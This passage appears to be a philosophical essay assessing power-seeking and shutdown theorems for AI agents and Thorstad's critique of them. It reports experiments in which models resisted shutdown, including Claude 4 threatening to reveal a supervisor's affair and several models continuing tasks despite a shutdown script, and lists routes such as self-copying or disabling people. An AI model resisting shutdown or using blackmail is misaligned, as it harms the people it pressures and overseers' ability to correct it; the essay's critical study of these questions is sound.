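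Small departures from exact symmetry weaken the argument less. In the two-room environment, suppose that every option in one room has a counterpart in the other that earns within 1 unit of it once the rooms' rewards are swapped. If the left room beats the right by more than 2 units under some reward function, then the right room beats the left after the swap, because the best right option now earns at most 1 unit less than the best left option did before, and the best left option earns at most 1 unit more than the best right option did. But if a reward function favours the left room by 2 units or less, the swap may not make the right room better, and an orbit could consist mostly of such functions.

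Optimality may be the least realistic assumption. An early critic told Turner that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need unlimited computation, so studying it reveals little about agents that can exist. Turner defended optimal policies as a simplified first step, but later said that not listening had been a serious error.

Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem requires only a retargetable procedure, not an optimal policy or a fully visible environment. Krakovna and Kramár use this theorem, but to show retargetability they again assume a finite, fully visible environment and an agent that acts optimally for its learned goal. So none of these results covers an imperfect agent that learns its goal in training and then acts in a partly hidden environment.

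### Why tests of one model cannot settle a claim about most goals

Researchers could test retargetability directly by training many agents with the same method in the same environment, each with a different assignment of rewards, and counting how many avoid shutdown. The environment could have nine rooms and a shutdown state that all give reward in the same way. If each of the ten places has the highest reward equally often, and the method reliably finds the best place, nine in ten agents will avoid shutdown. If the rewards have no effect, as with DQN in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents will all tend to do the same thing.

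The best-known shutdown experiments instead test finished systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two. In one, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

The other, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

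An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resisting it to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the prompt included either an explanation of how to let the shutdown happen or a statement that a more capable system would replace them.

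Thorstad argues that these results are weak evidence about catastrophic situations because they come from a single task that involved no serious harm, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He adds that the first result is not very surprising, since the models were instructed to finish the problems and shutdown would have interrupted them.

The results are even weaker evidence about most goals, and more trials on the same models wouldn't help. A hundred runs of one model measure how reliably that model behaves in a certain way, but they all come from one training outcome. If 90% of reward settings produced agents that avoid shutdown, training one agent and finding that it avoids shutdown would be only 1.8 times as likely as if 50% did.

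The thirteen models are not random draws either. They differ in much more than their rewards, and their designers chose those rewards to produce useful assistants. The experimenters could redirect the models by changing their instructions, but a written instruction is not a list of numbers that one can permute, so there is no orbit in which to count a majority.

Some theorems are better suited to claims about a single model, which tests of that model can support. Elliott Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make someone less likely to press it or make them more likely to. Thorstad reports that, under six assumptions about its preferences, an agent that prefers what happens if nobody presses the button will reliably act to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably act to cause one. Applying the theorem requires information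 about what the agent prefers, which a good experiment might provide, but it doesn't require counting goals. We need a claim about "most" agents only if we ask how many would prefer to keep running.

Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent wants in general from what it wants once someone has asked it to stop. For example, a dog may want to eat something unpleasant it has found but still drop it when its owner says so.

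### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

At the end of their paper, Turner and colleagues imagine a real agent that starts to misbehave. They conclude that agents that maximize average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". This applies their result about terminal states to a case outside the model. They also conjecture that, at discount rates close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This goes beyond anything they prove, and they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking disempowers others.

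An MDP has only one decision-maker, and other people or players are part of the rules that determine what happens next. In a tic-tac-toe example in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the opponent follows a fixed policy. The agent is in a position where five of its moves end the game and a sixth continues it, giving access to five other final boards. With independent uniform rewards and a discount rate near 1, continuing is optimal with probability 50% and each of the other moves with probability 10%. So the agent tends to keep its options open, but in a real game this would keep the opponent's options open too. POWER measures only what the agent can achieve, so it can't show whether anyone else has lost anything.

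Turner and colleagues cite experiments with two-player games in which an agent became hostile when it minimized a human player's influence over the game, and helpful when it maximized that influence. These experiments show that disempowering people is harmful, but not that an agent seeking power for itself would disempower them.

Thorstad calls his objection to this part of the argument "premise shifting". He considers an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which some misaligned AI systems seek power over humans and eventually disempower all of humanity. Thorstad thinks the argument needs a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as power, to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. On his reading, the theorems at best support a different claim, that an agent already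 pursuing such goals will resist being shut down. That would answer people who say we could simply switch off a dangerous system, but it wouldn't show that agents are likely to have dangerous goals.

Part of this objection is that an agent can find something useful without pursuing it. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This point has more force against informal arguments than against the theorems, where the reward function is supposed to include everything the agent cares about, so any scruples about robbery already affect which policy is optimal. His doubt about which reward functions agents will have still applies, as does the question of how much power they would seek.

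The claim that Thorstad attributes to the theorems also seems too narrow. The theorems don't assume that an agent's goals are dangerous, and an agent with a harmless goal may do better by avoiding shutdown. If that agent had to overpower people to stay on, its harmless goal could lead to the catastrophe that Carlsmith describes. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown.

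Thorstad considers two ways to defend the conjecture about resources. The first is that an agent keeps more options open by taking as many resources as it can, which also stops people from using them to limit its choices. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that a future without people might offer the agent fewer choices, and adds that even an agent that values its options might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the theorems already show that agents seek power. But power in this sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

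In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad narrows the question to whether an agent would accept shutdown when its own actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. A catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent that ordinarily resists shutdown may have reason to accept it then. An agent that only wants to count the grains of sand on an island has no such reason, unless it needs people to help it count.

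The theorems about shutdown also treat all the ways of staying on alike. An agent might avoid shutdown by being useful enough that nobody wants to switch it off, by persuading its operators, by copying itself to another computer or by disabling everyone who could reach the switch. In a model with a single shutdown state, all of these count as avoiding it. The environment determines which of them are possible and what each would require, and the theorems hold the environment fixed while permuting the rewards.
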